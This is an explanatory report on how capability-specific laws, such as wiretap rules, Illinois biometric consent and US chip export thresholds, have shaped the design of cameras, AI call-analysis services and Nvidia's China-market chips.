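# How Bans on Specific Capabilities Have Shaped Hardware and Software

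## How a legal limit on one capability reaches product design

A capability-specific rule is a law that limits one function of a product, by ban, licence or consent requirement, and leaves the rest of the product alone. US federal law, for example, restricts recording other people's conversations but does not cover a camera that records no sound. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they scan the geometry of someone's face. US export rules require a licence to ship chips above a stated computing speed to China. In each case, the maker can keep selling the product if it changes something about it. A design response is a change that a maker makes because of such a rule. Hardware and software makers have devised design responses for decades, and AI developers now face the same kind of rule.

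### Capabilities, uses, outcomes and whole products

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates three things a lawmaker can target: how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. A rule on uses restricts whoever operates the product. San Francisco and Boston barred public authorities from using face recognition for law enforcement, and no camera maker had to alter a camera as a result. The Illinois law is capability-specific because it applies to the scan itself, almost regardless of what the company wants it for. The boundary between the two kinds of rule is blurry, since Schuett lists face recognition as a use but a legislature can write either kind of rule about it.

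Rules on outcomes work differently from limits on capabilities. In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes between commands to adopt a means (install ventilation) and commands to reach an end (keep the contaminant in the air below a given concentration). *A System for Effective Rule Design*, also in The Regulatory Review, further distinguishes between rules on a contributor to a problem and rules on the problem itself. A capability is a contributor, since a microphone harms nobody until someone uses it to eavesdrop. A pure outcome rule would punish the eavesdropping and leave everyone free to work out how to prevent it.

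Other rules cover whole products, such as a requirement that a regulator approve an AI model before its release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a debate in AI policy over whether to regulate models or their uses. Supporters of regulating models say it puts the compliance burden on developers and leaves users free. Those who prefer regulating uses say it lets developers experiment, though the Carnegie Endowment warns that such rules can be just as onerous. A rule on a specific capability can also put the burden on developers, but only for one function.

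Schuett argues that legal definitions based on capabilities tend to be precise, because a system often either can do something or cannot, and that they remain usable as technology advances. But they can also cover products that don't need regulating. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects, but only the robot is likely to need regulating for it. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements in a definition, as the statutes on recording, faces and chips do. The export rules combine a performance figure with a destination, and the Illinois law combines a type of scan with a type of collector (private entities, with exceptions for banks and government contractors).

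### When a permission requirement works as a ban

Few of these laws are flat bans. The closest is a section of the Wiretap Act, the U.S. federal law on intercepting communications. It makes it a crime to intentionally make or ship a device if you know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060* notes exceptions for communications providers and law enforcement officers. It also notes that advertising a device for secret interception is illegal even if the device is mainly useful for something else, and even if the advertised recording would be lawful.

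The U.S. Code (2023) permits recording a conversation if the person recording takes part in it or one participant has agreed beforehand. Some states require all participants to agree.

The burden of a consent requirement depends on whom the product scans or records. A phone that unlocks by face scans its owner, who can agree during set-up, but a camera over a shop door scans everyone who walks in. The shop cannot get written consent from each person before they enter, and software meant to skip people who had not signed would first have to scan their faces to identify them. Similarly, the owner of an unattended camera that records sound in a corridor takes no part in the conversations it picks up, so the owner's consent does not meet the requirement. For products like these, requiring consent in advance amounts to a ban, at least where the law protects passers-by.

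Courts have disagreed about whether the difficulty of getting consent is a reason to read a consent law narrowly. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a man who had no Facebook account sued because the company had analysed his face in photographs that other people uploaded. SCC Online's *Does Facebook’s face signature capturing violate Biometric Information Privacy Act?* recounts that the trial judge thought the Illinois law could not reach that far, because Facebook would be in the impossible position of getting consent from every stranger caught on camera. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in June 2024. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify*, the judges held that the statute protects non-users whether or not they have any relationship with the company, so on this reading the difficulty of getting consent does not excuse the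 company.

A licence comes from the state, not from the person affected. A licence requirement works as a ban when the state refuses the licence or decides too late for a product with a short commercial life. It can also be a ban for some firms and close to a formality for others. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, extended a licence requirement on advanced chips to shipments anywhere in the world, but provided ways to avoid it. One was for the chip's designer to be on an approved list, which initially included Nvidia, Apple and Intel. Companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China could not apply.

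### From the statute to the product

According to Coglianese, every rule has a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. A maker wants to know which products the rule covers, who is liable, what the penalties are, and what is the cheapest way to change a product so the definition no longer covers it.

A law's definitions often leave more room than its purpose would suggest. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs, so a company may store portraits without asking anyone, provided it does not measure the faces in them. *Zellmer* narrowed the definition further by holding that data must be capable of identifying a person before the act applies. Meta won the case because its "face signatures", numbers computed from a face, could not identify anybody. Perkins Coie points out that the ruling leaves open whether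 data counts if a company could use it to identify people only after a good deal of engineering work. Until courts settle that, designers know to make data less identifying but not how far they must go.

A limit's effect also depends on the unit it applies to. In Coglianese's example, a pollution limit on each smokestack requires every smokestack to comply, while a limit on the whole factory lets the owner offset a dirty chimney with a clean one. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar problem with chips. A customer could order a piece of silicon just under the size that prompted scrutiny, then have another company package it into a component that exceeded the limit.

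That size was a proxy, something measurable that a rule uses in place of the capability it is meant to limit. The government was concerned about military and other dangerous uses of advanced AI, and the rule regulated chip performance, itself a proxy for those uses. But a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, often cannot verify performance from the design files, and its contracts may forbid it to look. So the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to things a foundry can check, the number of transistors and the generation of the manufacturing process. It had earlier treated more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, but had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the restricted performance. Proxies are hard to avoid when the capability does not exist yet. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes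 this point about AI models, whose abilities can emerge unpredictably in training, so a duty that applies before training cannot depend on what the finished model will do.

Whether a product changes depends on who is liable. The device section of the Wiretap Act applies to makers, which gives them a reason to redesign. The recording section applies to whoever does the recording, so a maker can reasonably sell the microphone with a warning and leave compliance to the buyer. Under the Illinois act, the private entity that collects or possesses the scan is liable, which gives a company a motive to build products whose data it never receives. In the 2025 chip rule, the Bureau put the reporting duty on foundries because a few foundries deal with a much larger number of designers.

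The penalties for a violation vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* puts the maximum for illegal wiretapping at five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, plus civil damages. The Illinois damages are smaller, at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, but they add up across everyone affected. Suppose a photo service scans a million residents without written consent. Its expected cost is *p* × *N* × *D*, where *p* is the probability of losing in court, *N* is the number of people and *D* is the damages per person. At $1,000 each and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing, that is $10 million. If the feature earns less than that in Illinois, the service is better off disabling it there. In August 2024 the Illinois General Assembly limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same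 method, so repeated scans of one person by that method no longer increase the total.

The maker uses those figures to look for the cheapest response to the limit. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) treats software design as one of several ways a group can reduce the burden of a law it dislikes. Lobbying is another. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1993 to regulate dietary supplements like drugs, the industry got Congress to limit the agency's authority. Wu also distinguishes two ways of avoiding an existing law. Evasion lowers the chance of being punished for breaking it, as a radar detector does. "Avoision", a term from the legal scholar Leo Katz, exploits the gap between a law's goal and its wording, as when a parent who cannot deduct a gift to her son arranges an elaborate loan to the same effect. Wu's programmer looks for such gaps, as a tax lawyer does.

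Wu does not think software can be designed to get around every law. File-sharing programs got around copyright because enforcement depended on intermediaries that the programs could eliminate, and because most people saw little wrong in copying music at home. Few other areas of law have both weaknesses.

The main design responses to capability-specific rules are these:

- The maker omits the part, as with a camera that has no microphone.
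- The maker builds under the number, choosing a specification just below the threshold, the figure above which the rule restricts a product.
- The maker switches the function off by place, using a region lock that disables it for users in a given state or country.
- The maker moves the processing, for instance from its own servers to the customer's phone, so that it never holds the regulated data.
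- The maker substitutes another method that does a similar job outside the definition, such as searching video for a person's clothing instead of their face.
- The maker builds the product to resist modification, so that buyers cannot easily restore what it took out.
- The maker has the product refuse the task, as a photocopier does when it detects a banknote.

Some design changes made to comply with a legal limit remove the capability, while others only satisfy the wording of the law. Removing the microphone from a camera, for example, means it cannot record conversations. But a chip one per cent under a limit is, for most purposes, as capable as the chips the limit was meant to stop.

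Makers also over-comply, removing or withholding more than the rule requires, usually to avoid legal risk. A photo service that switches off face scanning across Illinois withholds it even from residents who would have signed a release. The law allows scanning with a release, but collecting and storing releases costs money, a mistake could bring a class action, and the company counts the users who lose the feature only as lost revenue. Vague definitions and high damages both encourage over-compliance. The same statute can lead to avoision at a firm with good lawyers and over-compliance at a firm unwilling to test the law's limits.

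### Signs that a law caused a design

Products gain and lose features for many reasons, and sellers only occasionally explain why one is missing. BrickHouse Security, which sells hidden cameras, prints on many of its product pages: "Due to federal regulations, this camera does not record audio." A statement by the maker or seller is the most direct sign of legal cause, and good evidence of what the company believes or wants customers to believe. But the company may have misread the law, done more than it requires, or used it as an excuse to save the price of a part. The notice is plausible for a hidden camera, because adding a microphone would bring it close to the federal device ban, but it would be much less plausible for a camera in plain view. The law may also be only one of several reasons. Stanley (2023), in *Firestorm Over Green Bay City Hall Surveillance Microphones*, attributes the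 lack of audio in most public cameras to recording law, but also reports that the microphones built into some professional cameras are usually too poor for audio surveillance.

A difference in a product across a border can be strong evidence that a law shaped its design, particularly when the same model has a function in one state and lacks it in the next. But neighbouring markets can also differ in demand, price or other laws, and a company may not have launched the feature everywhere yet. The absence of a difference is weak evidence that a law had no effect, because a maker that finds two versions too expensive may build every unit to suit the strictest jurisdiction.

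A company that changes a product soon after a law passes may be responding to the law or to bad publicity, since legislatures tend to act when a technology is already in the news. It is also easy to compare products around the wrong date. Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, but Perkins Coie dates the first lawsuit under it to 2015. A company that redesigned its software in 2016 would have been responding to the litigation rather than the law's passage, if to either, and a comparison of products just before and just after 2008 would have missed the change.

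Specifications that cluster just below a legal threshold are the most persuasive sign that the limit shaped the design, since few buyers have their own reason to want performance at that level. The regulator may instead have set the threshold just above existing products to spare them, but specifications from before the rule can usually settle this. Misreporting is harder to detect. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2025 that designers might misstate a chip's performance to the foundry, in which case the cluster would exist only in the reported figures. Even a real cluster does not show that the capability fell. In October 2023 the Bureau tightened its limits after learning that chips the original limits allowed could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips.

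## Why public cameras record pictures but not sound

Security cameras in American public places usually film people without recording what they say. Federal law is a likely reason, since the Wiretap Act restricts recording conversations but not filming without sound. But home doorbell cameras are subject to the same act and record sound, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

### What the Wiretap Act covers

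The Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and extended to electronic messages in 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a "wire, oral, or electronic communication". For a microphone in a corridor, the relevant category is oral communication, which the statute defines as speech by someone who shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it, "under circumstances justifying such expectation". The Justice Department's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"* gives examples from the act's legislative history: people can normally expect privacy at home or in an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A corridor in a public building is less private than an office but more private than an open field.

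Intercepting a communication means using a device to acquire its contents, defined as information about the substance or meaning of what someone said. A sensor that measures only a room's noise level doesn't acquire contents, but an audio recorder does, so its owner needs an exception to the ban on interception.

The main exception applies when one participant consents, and that participant may be the person recording. It does not apply if the recording is made to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy), as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains. The owner of an unattended camera takes no part in the conversations and so cannot supply that consent, but can put up a sign. People who read the sign and keep talking have arguably agreed to the recording. They also have a weaker claim to expect privacy, as one contributor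 says in *Do privacy concerns limit use of audio features in video cameras*, a panel discussion among security-industry specialists.

About a dozen states, including California, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, generally require consent from everyone in a recorded conversation, not just one participant. The difference matters a great deal to a journalist who records her own phone calls, but less to the owner of an unattended camera, who has nobody's consent.

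Section 2512 of the federal criminal code separately bans making or selling devices "primarily useful" for secret interception. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Devices primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception* (1999) quotes the Senate committee that explained the ban in 1968. The committee wanted to reach "a relatively narrow category of devices", such as a transmitter built into a martini olive and microphones disguised as wristwatches, fountain pens or cigarette packs. A product would not be banned just for being small, and broadcasters could keep the directional microphones they used at sports events. Courts have read the section in the same way. *United States v. Herring* quotes an earlier decision, *Schweihs*, in which the court found that Congress had deliberately not banned equipment designed for ordinary, open uses, even if someone could also use it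 secretly.

The Customs ruling applied this test to cameras. CCTV Corp. wanted to import small cameras with microphones for homes and shops, some of them in ball-shaped housings about three and a half inches long. Customs accepted that a buyer might use one secretly, but it allowed the imports because the cameras looked like cameras and the company could have made them much smaller if it had wanted to hide them. A maker can therefore put a microphone in a visible camera with little risk under section 2512.

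### Why silent video falls outside the act

The leading decisions on silent video come from criminal cases in which the police hid cameras indoors. In the early 1980s the FBI was investigating the FALN, a Puerto Rican separatist group that bombed buildings in several American cities. With a judge's permission, agents put microphones and television cameras in the group's Chicago safe houses. They wanted pictures because they expected the members to drown out their conversations with a radio and build bombs in silence. The trial judge threw out the videotapes but kept the sound recordings, and the government appealed.

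In *United States v. Torres*, Posner (1984) reversed that order for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The act at that time defined interception as the "aural acquisition" of a communication, and Posner reasoned that a camera picks up no sound and that a man silently making a bomb is not communicating. He also thought Congress had not mentioned television in 1968 because cameras were then too bulky and noisy to hide.

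In 1986 Congress changed the definition of interception to "aural or other acquisition". Interception no longer had to involve hearing, which weakened the first part of Posner's argument but did not affect the second. *United States v. Koyomejian* (Trott, 1992) concerned a Los Angeles jewellery business that the FBI suspected of laundering drug money. Agents had applied for hidden microphones under the Wiretap Act and for silent cameras under the ordinary rules on search warrants. The cameras filmed nine of the defendants receiving, counting and packing cash. Trott wrote for an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He held that the act neither prohibits nor regulates silent video, because filming a room does not capture a wire, oral or electronic communication.

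He relied partly on a 1986 Senate report that discussed closed-circuit television directly. The committee wrote that if the police install their own camera in a meeting, capturing the sound is an interception but capturing the images is not. (Tapping into somebody else's video feed is also an interception, because the feed is an electronic communication.) Adding a microphone to a camera therefore brings only the sound under the act, and a designer who removes the microphone can be confident that the act no longer applies.

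Hidden police cameras still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. Trott required the police to show, among other things, that ordinary methods had failed or would probably fail, and capped filming at 30 days unless a judge extended it. Visible cameras in public places face fewer limits. The UNC School of Government, which advises local officials in North Carolina, notes that statutes generally do not restrict police cameras aimed at streets and parks, and that courts have traditionally found no reasonable expectation of privacy in what anyone can see.

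The legal distinction between sound and pictures does not depend on which is more intrusive. Posner thought that secretly filming people in a private place invades their privacy more than recording what they say. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that sound can be more intrusive, since video of two old friends walking down a street is dull but their conversation might be compromising. Both may be right, because Posner was considering a hidden camera in an apartment and Stanley a street. *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston*, given on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked a Senate subcommittee to extend the act to secret video. *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies* (2025) still treats silent video as an area of concern.

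### How much of the silence the law explains

The best evidence on how common microphones are is expert testimony rather than a count. It comes from Ethan Ace of IPVM, a firm that researches surveillance equipment, who told Stanley that installers rarely fit cameras with working microphones outside special places such as police interrogation rooms, and that owners who have microphones rarely switch them on. An installer in Nashville told a television station that it adds audio only if the customer asks for it. The industry panel's editor wrote that most surveillance cameras are "capable of providing audio", while Ace said that only a minority of professional models have built-in microphones. Both statements can be true if "capable" includes cameras with a socket for an external microphone. Either way, many owners could record sound but choose not to.

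BrickHouse Security's *A Primer on Privacy, Consent, and US Recording Laws* explains the notices on the company's hidden cameras. A motion-activated camera can record people while its owner is away, when nobody in the conversation has consented, so BrickHouse leaves out the sound. It treats cameras in pens and wristwatches differently because the wearer takes part in the conversation and can consent to recording it. BrickHouse can also enable sound on some of its hidden cameras for police customers. Those models must already contain the parts to record sound, which suggests that BrickHouse isn't leaving it out to save money on parts.

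BrickHouse's reading of the law is debatable, though. The consent exception applies to the ban on recording, but the text of Section 2512 has no exception for a buyer who plans to take part in the conversation. The 1968 Senate committee also named wristwatches and fountain pens as disguises it wanted to ban. A prosecutor could find the pen with a microphone harder to excuse than a motion-activated camera in plain view. The law has influenced BrickHouse's products, but through the company's own interpretation.

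Cost is a weak explanation for why public cameras don't record sound, since makers of home cameras are at least as keen to save on parts and still include microphones. Carlsen (2023) reports in *Do Security Cameras Have Audio, and is it Legal?* that most modern Wi-Fi cameras have built-in microphones and record sound along with video. It is also hard to argue that customers have no interest in sound.

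Poor sound quality is a better explanation. A microphone high on a wall in a noisy station will pick up few intelligible words, while a doorbell is a metre from the person speaking. Stanley reports that installers typically have to fit separate microphones for customers who want audio surveillance. But the law may be partly responsible for the poor quality, because manufacturers have little reason to improve microphones that most buyers will leave off. Low demand is also hard to separate from the law, since a buyer whose lawyer has advised against audio will not ask for it. One member of the industry panel said that, regardless of the law, people accept cameras but dislike having strangers record their conversations.

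Under the same law, doorbell cameras can still record sound while ceiling cameras do not, because their legal positions differ. A doorbell is in plain view, so section 2512 is unlikely to apply to its maker. The homeowner often uses it to talk to the visitor, and federal law requires the consent of only one participant in a conversation. When it records two neighbours chatting on the pavement, the homeowner may well be breaking the law, but the neighbours are unlikely to find out or to sue. A city or a shopping centre records thousands of strangers, has a legal department and is worth suing. The law therefore explains well why hidden cameras lack sound, since their sellers face liability. For visible cameras, it better explains why institutions leave microphones off than why makers leave them out.

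### The microphones in Green Bay city hall

Between 2021 and 2022, Green Bay, Wisconsin, added audio equipment to existing security cameras in the hallways on two floors of its city hall. According to WPR's *Green Bay settles audio device lawsuit, ending a year-long legal battle*, the city was worried about security after it became a target of conspiracy theories about the 2020 election. The city listed at least three incidents in which members of the public had verbally assaulted staff or a journalist. It put up no signs at first, and few people knew about the microphones until a city council member asked for them to be removed in early 2023.

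The city then posted signs, but the Wisconsin Senate, a state senator and other plaintiffs sued within weeks. In March 2023 a county judge, Marc Hammer, ordered the city to turn the microphones off while the case continued. He reasoned that anyone talking in the building was entitled to some privacy, according to NBC 26's *Judge orders Green Bay City Hall audio recording devices be temporarily turned off*. The council voted soon afterwards to remove the devices and banned listening devices from the building.

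The city never admitted breaking the law. It settled in 2024 for $200,000 in one agreement and $100,000 in another, and state Senate officials put the total cost of settlements and lawyers at $500,000. A criminal investigation lasted until April 2026. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Green Bay mayor cleared in city hall recording probe* (2026) reports that the special prosecutors did not think they could prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt. The mayor had installed the microphones with the city attorney's advice, which one of the prosecutors said "complicates any prosecution", according to NBC 26's *No charges for Green Bay Mayor in recording investigation*.

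Another lawsuit, by former council member Chris Wery, was in federal court in June 2026. WTAQ's *Schedule set for federal lawsuit over microphones in Green Bay City Hall* (2026) reports that the two sides were discussing a settlement, and that the judge had set deadlines into the following spring but no trial date. The city argues that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in its hallways. Neither side's lawyers had yet listened to the recordings.

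After more than three years of litigation, no court had made a final ruling on whether the microphones were illegal. The uncertainty alone was expensive. Other cities can avoid that uncertainty by leaving their cameras silent, even where recording sound might be lawful, which is a common form of over-compliance. Leaving out a microphone is also easy to reverse, since Green Bay just attached new equipment to its existing cameras.

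### Gunshot detectors

A gunshot detector cannot work without a microphone. ShotSpotter, a system that many American police departments have bought, places acoustic sensors on rooftops and poles and locates a shot by comparing when the sound reached each sensor. Because the system has to listen, its makers limited how much speech it keeps. Each sensor stores recent sound and then overwrites it. When software detects a bang that might be a gunshot, the system sends a short clip to human reviewers, who decide whether to alert the police. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University reviewed the system's privacy protections, and the company agreed to cut the time that sensors store sound from 72 hours to 30.

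The design makes it hard to use the sensors to follow conversations, but they can still record a voice close to a gunshot. Prosecutors have offered such recordings as evidence at least twice. In *People v. Johnson* a California court admitted one. In *Commonwealth v. Denison* (2015) a Massachusetts judge excluded a recording of voices in the street because the state's wiretap law, which is stricter than the federal act, protected them. Neither decision settles the question for other states. Deleting most of the sound makes such disputes less frequent, but recording even a few seconds of speech can still be illegal.

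### From recorded calls to AI vendors

Companies that record phone calls have kept recording by playing a notice that "this call may be recorded". A caller who hears it and stays on the line has in effect consented. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court considered a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them. Georgia requires only one participant's consent, but the court applied California's stricter rule. It said that a company does not break that rule if it announces the recording at the start of the call. A business with customers in many states can play the notice to everyone instead of sorting callers by location, so callers also hear it in states that don't require it.

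AI has complicated this arrangement because the company that answers the phone often sends the call to another firm's software for transcription and analysis. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 forbids outsiders to read or learn the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on it, and sets damages at $5,000 per violation. A participant cannot eavesdrop on its own call, so the vendor's liability depends on whether it is an outsider or just a tool of the company that hired it, like a tape recorder. According to National Law Review, courts generally treat software as a tool if it only captures the data and stores it for the customer to analyse.

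Judges disagree about when a vendor's tool counts as a third party to a conversation. The law firm ZwillGen describes two tests. The "extension test" requires the plaintiff to allege that the vendor used the data for its own purposes, while the "capability test" requires only an allegation that the vendor could have done so. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) traces the capability test to *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a 2023 ruling by a federal trial court in California.

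In February 2025 another judge of that court applied the capability test to Google, whose software helps companies run call centres. Google argued in *Ambriz v. Google* that it merely supplied a tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* recounts that the judge refused to read a requirement of actual use into the statute's whole wiretapping section. The judge also counted Google's terms of service against it, because they gave it a conditional right to use the data. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes the judge's remark that it would be "illogical" for Google to grant itself a right to do something it could not do.

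Judges have applied the test to other products too:

- **Pizza orders.** In August 2025 a judge let a customer sue ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for Domino's. The customer said she thought she was talking to a Domino's employee. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* notes her allegation that the vendor used the calls to improve its own product.
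- **Hospice calls.** The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed a claim against VITAS, a hospice operator that used software from a company called Invoca to analyse more than 90,000 calls a year. The court found Invoca capable of using the data for its own purposes, and held that VITAS might be liable for helping it get the calls. In another case about Invoca, Holland & Knight (2026) reports, the court also adopted the capability test, though the plaintiffs there alleged actual use as well.
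- **Meeting notes.** In August 2026 a judge allowed eavesdropping claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings, on allegations that it kept conversations and trained its models on them. Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that the judge dismissed other claims, including some from plaintiffs who had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

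All of these rulings came early in the cases, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and none found a vendor liable. The capability test is much stricter than the federal rule on devices. Customs admitted the ball-shaped cameras even though someone could have misused them, because their design did not make eavesdropping their main use. Under the California test, a vendor whose main business is ordinary can still count as an outsider because of what it could do with the data.

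Capability alone has not been enough at every stage of a case. The wiretapping section also requires that the vendor read a message, or try to, while it is in transit. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a July 2025 decision about a shoe company's website chat, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a customer whose evidence showed at most that the vendor could read her messages. Another retailer won a similar case after its expert showed that the vendor's system could not have intercepted chats in transit, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026). A company can thus win because of how the system is designed, but perhaps only after paying to gather evidence and hire experts. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that *Popa v. Microsoft*, an August 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on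 when a privacy plaintiff has suffered enough harm to sue in federal court, also undermines claims based on capability alone.

Courts have decided some cases based on the phone service rather than on what the AI does. *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025), by Dialpad's lawyers at Keker, Van Nest & Peters, reports that a San Francisco court dismissed a suit against the company in December 2025 because Dialpad is a phone company, which CIPA exempts, and its AI is part of the phone service. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ruled for Papa John's on a section of CIPA about recording calls made on cordless and mobile phones. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that she read the section as not requiring consent when one side uses internet telephony. If other courts agree,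 an AI vendor could reduce its risk by changing how it carries calls while analysing them as before. That would be avoision in Wu's sense, since callers would get no more privacy.

To meet the capability test directly, a vendor has to give up the ability to use its customers' calls. It can remove any such right from its contracts and build the system so that its staff and training software cannot reach the recordings. The contract alone may not be enough, since a vendor that has promised not to use recordings could still be technically able to. Either change means losing valuable material for improving speech software. Disclosure requires less sacrifice, and Morrison Foerster advises makers of AI notetakers to give clear notice of the tool. The usual recording announcement may not cover this use, because a caller who agrees to let a pizza shop record the call has not obviously agreed to let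 a software company use it to train software.

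## Chips and sensors built to fall just under export limits

A camera maker can avoid the Wiretap Act by removing the microphone. US export limits on AI chips are numerical, so a chipmaker can instead keep nearly the whole product and reduce one specification until the chip falls below the limit. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips developers use to train AI models, has done this repeatedly. The US government has revised its limits several times since October 2022, and Nvidia designed chips for China to fit both the 2022 and 2023 versions.

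### The 2022 rule and the slower connection

The first rule, from October 2022, covered a data-centre chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, met both conditions, at 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s.

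The rule covered only chips that met both its computing-speed and data-transfer conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either one. It reduced data transfer, which affected its customers less. The A800, which Nvidia announced about a month after the rule, calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. Nvidia then turned its newer H100 into the H800 in the same way, reducing the interconnect from 900 to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so the reduction had to be one that customers could not undo.

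These are approximate figures for the main server versions of the chips Nvidia has sold or adapted for China:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Speed × bit length | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
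| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The interconnect matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. An exchange that takes two seconds over the A100's links takes three over the A800's. Software can offset part of this delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later designed its training around the H800's slower links. For work that fits on one chip, the A800 and H800 performed almost as well as the A100 and H100.

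The A800 and H800 were therefore close to pure avoision in Wu's sense. They were legal to sell for about a year.

### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap. It dropped the interconnect condition, kept the existing speed threshold and added a limit on performance density, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023). The A800 and H800 were now controlled on the basis of speed alone.

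The Bureau also renamed the speed measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more tightly, because companies had complained that there were several ways to do the old calculation. The technical notes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints, give the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

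MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (*D* = *A* × *B* + *C*). Datasheets count this as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the maker adds up their TPPs.

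Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different precision. Chips typically do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If the scores differ between precisions, the highest counts. The speed must be for "dense" calculations, which do not skip zeros. Nvidia's brochures often quote the speed with skipping, which is twice as high.

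The formula for density is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means those made with advanced manufacturing processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process. But the definition includes "all die area" of the advanced dies, so circuits that the maker has switched off appear to count as area while adding nothing to TPP.

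The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the density limit addresses the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 match one with 4,800. If each has a die of 270 square millimetres, its density is 5.93 and it falls into the most tightly controlled tier. The same chip on a die of just over 500 square millimetres has a density below 3.2 and needs no licence under the test. Buyers can still combine these larger-die chips, but the maker has to use nearly twice as much expensive silicon for each one. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 face no density limit at all, so buyers can still use the workaround if they are willing to connect and power a great many weak chips.

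The Bureau of Industry and Security still saw a possible use for interconnect limits. In the same document, it asked for designs that would let a chip work in small groups but not in the huge clusters that train the most capable models. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely among themselves, but the group could exchange only 1 GB/s with the outside in at least one direction. The A800's interconnect was 400 times as fast. Each chip would identify itself to the others cryptographically, using keys in tamperproof hardware. The Bureau said it might exempt such products from the controls if the limit was difficult to circumvent.

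### The H20 under the 2023 test

Nvidia's main response to the 2023 rule was the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits it performs 296 trillion, which gives the same result. It uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The 2023 test has four branches, and a data-centre chip that meets any one of them is subject to control:

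| Branch | TPP | Performance density | Result for the H20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | TPP too low |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | TPP high enough, density too low |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | density within range, TPP too low by 32 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | TPP high enough, density too low |

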